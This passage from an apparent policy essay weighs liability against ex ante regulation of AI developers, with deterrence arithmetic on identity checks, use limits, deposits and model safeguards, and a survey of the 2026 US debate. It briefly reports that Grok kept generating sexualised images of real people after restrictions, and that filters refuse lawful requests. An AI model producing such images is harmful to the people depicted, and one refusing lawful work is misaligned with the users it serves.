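Rules that apply before harm are better suited to catastrophes because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage and may escape suit. A disaster on that scale would prompt intense investigation, so the developer seems less likely than an ordinary user to go unnoticed. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular developer when several companies have modified or deployed the model. They also point to harms such as election interference, which can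 affect millions of people without giving any of them a clear injury to sue over.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, since courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone all the time. Mass violations remove much of this advantage, because ten thousand lawsuits cost far more than checking whether one platform has installed a filter.

In a separate model, Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is generally best. A regulator that can't see how risky each firm is sets a minimum standard that suits most of them, and liability gives unusually risky firms a reason to exceed it. Liability can't provide that incentive for the part of a harm that nobody could pay for, so the minimum standard has to be higher for catastrophic risks.

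Rules that apply before harm also need sanctions, but the sanctions don't have to be as large as the harm. In the example of the $50 million safeguard, suppose an inspector has a 90% chance of noticing that it's missing and the fine is $100 million. The expected fine is then $90 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the company complies. The company can afford the fine, and the inspector can collect it before anyone is hurt. But the regulator has to know that the safeguard works, and the inspector has to be competent and honest.

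### Making violations harder to commit

Rules that apply before harm can also change parts of the deterrence calculation other than sanctions. Identity checks, limits on use and deposits raise the act cost, c, and safeguards in a model reduce the number of people who could commit the violation.

In the model of congestion, 10,000 people can each commit a violation for free, and enforcers must be able to impose more than 1,250 sanctions a month to rule out the outcome in which almost everyone violates. Raising the cost of the act to $40 lowers the required capacity to 450. Used alone, a safeguard that stops nine in ten of the possible violators lowers it to 125. The two measures together lower it to 45, so enforcers who can impose 100 sanctions a month would need both.

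An identity check raises the act cost once, when someone opens an account. If getting through it costs a violator $40, it adds only 4 cents an image for someone who makes 1,000 images on that account. A limit on use makes the check more effective. If the platform allows ten edited pictures of people a day and closes an abusive account within a day, the same check adds $4 an image. The limit would hardly affect someone who wants to make just one image, though they still face the full $40. Identity checks also raise p, because they connect the account to a person.

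A deposit works partly as an act cost, since the violator needs the money before starting, and partly as a sanction that the platform has already collected. A $50 deposit returned after a year costs an honest user about $2.50 in interest at 5%, while a violator whom the platform catches loses the full $50 without a trial or court-enforced collection. The deposit is a small version of Shavell's minimum asset requirement and shares its drawback of excluding people who can't spare the money.

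All these measures burden people who have done nothing wrong. If ten million users each spend five minutes on an identity check and value their time at $20 an hour, the check costs them about $17 million in total. To justify that cost, it would have to prevent about 17,000 images that each do $1,000 of harm. The platform would also hold ten million identity records that someone could steal, and people who need anonymity, such as victims looking for help, might stay away.

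Safeguards in the model cost less per user, but they also block lawful requests. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter may refuse more lawful requests than harmful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein note that interventions closer to the source of the technology tend to be blunter, and that restricting a model's offensive abilities may also weaken its useful ones. For instance, a model that can't find flaws in software can't help the people who have to repair them.

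There is little measured evidence of how well these tools work, especially deposits. Grok kept making sexualised images of real people after X introduced restrictions, but Civitai's policy on likenesses had a measurable effect. Complaints about fake caller ID also fell once phone companies had to help verify callers' numbers, though that may not be the only reason. These results suggest that barriers reduce violations without ending them, as one would expect if they mostly stop casual users.

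Barriers are least reliable against the people most likely to cause a catastrophe. A $40 identity check would not deter a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded terrorist group. A safeguard against such users has to make the harmful act impossible, or at least make it require skills that very few people have.

### The 2026 dispute over liability and regulation

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for help to slow the development of the most powerful models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down on their own. He opposed both an antitrust exemption and an approval process that would override product liability, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

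Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, also favours liability. He warns that safety regulation could let a few large companies control the market and public policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

The columnist Andy Kessler called liability "much more effective than regulation" at making companies safe. His main example in *The Real AI Fear* (Kessler, 2026) is self-driving cars. BMW and Mercedes received approval in Germany for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but both paused their rollout in 2026. They blamed costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, since the carmaker rather than the driver would probably be at fault in a crash.

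If Kessler is right, liability can change what companies sell. But the carmakers needed a regulator's approval before they could offer the feature, so the example involves both liability and rules that apply before harm. Carmakers can also pay for a crash, so they are a poor guide to how liability would affect a company that might cause $1 trillion of harm. The pause made roads safer only if the system was more dangerous than the drivers it would have replaced.

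The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports strong liability but rejects using it as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he points to aviation, which has both. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked him why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley replied that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit is powerful. By 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

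The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a judgment, as Anthropic's switch from pirated books to printed ones suggests. But the threat is weaker when nobody knows what courts will decide, and it may take years of cases to find out.

The most developed case against new rules comes from Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that general laws on injury, fraud and contracts are already able to govern AI, and that legislatures have a long history of panicking over inventions, from the printing press to the lift. He expects early AI rules to go wrong for several reasons:

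- Regulators can't gather enough information about a technology that changes so quickly.
- Large companies have more to gain from shaping the rules than the public has from resisting them.
- Agencies find rules so slow and difficult to change that the rules become outdated.

These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical requirements. A law that told developers in 2023 exactly which tests to run would probably be useless by now. But these reasons are weaker objections to a duty to investigate risks, let outsiders check the work and report serious incidents, because such a duty can stay the same while the tests change. Dickinson's alternative, a general law of negligence, also relies on courts to award damages after harm, and a company can't pay damages with money it doesn't have.

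Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants independent experts or officials to have the power to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability still has advantages over regulation, because many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, and because judges can adapt to new technology case by case.

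Much of the dispute is about whether regulation would replace liability or add to it. Sacks reasonably objected to an approval process that overrides product liability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws. A company that won all three could use its regulator's approval as a defense against liability. Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together doesn't apply to that arrangement, because the company would lose its incentive to do better than the rule requires.

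Some people would also limit liability under state law. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, has argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws because differing liability rules could burden small developers and because judges lack technical expertise. LawAI, a research institute, replied that he underestimates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Differences between state laws do burden developers. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150.

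### What developers already have to do

American law requires fairly little of developers before harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. According to Ramakrishnan, these developers must adopt and disclose safety protocols against catastrophic misuse and against models that carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes without human oversight. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

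The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made in September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord isn't an ex ante rule, because no company has a legal duty to follow it, but it could still affect liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that broke commitments its competitors kept would therefore find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care.
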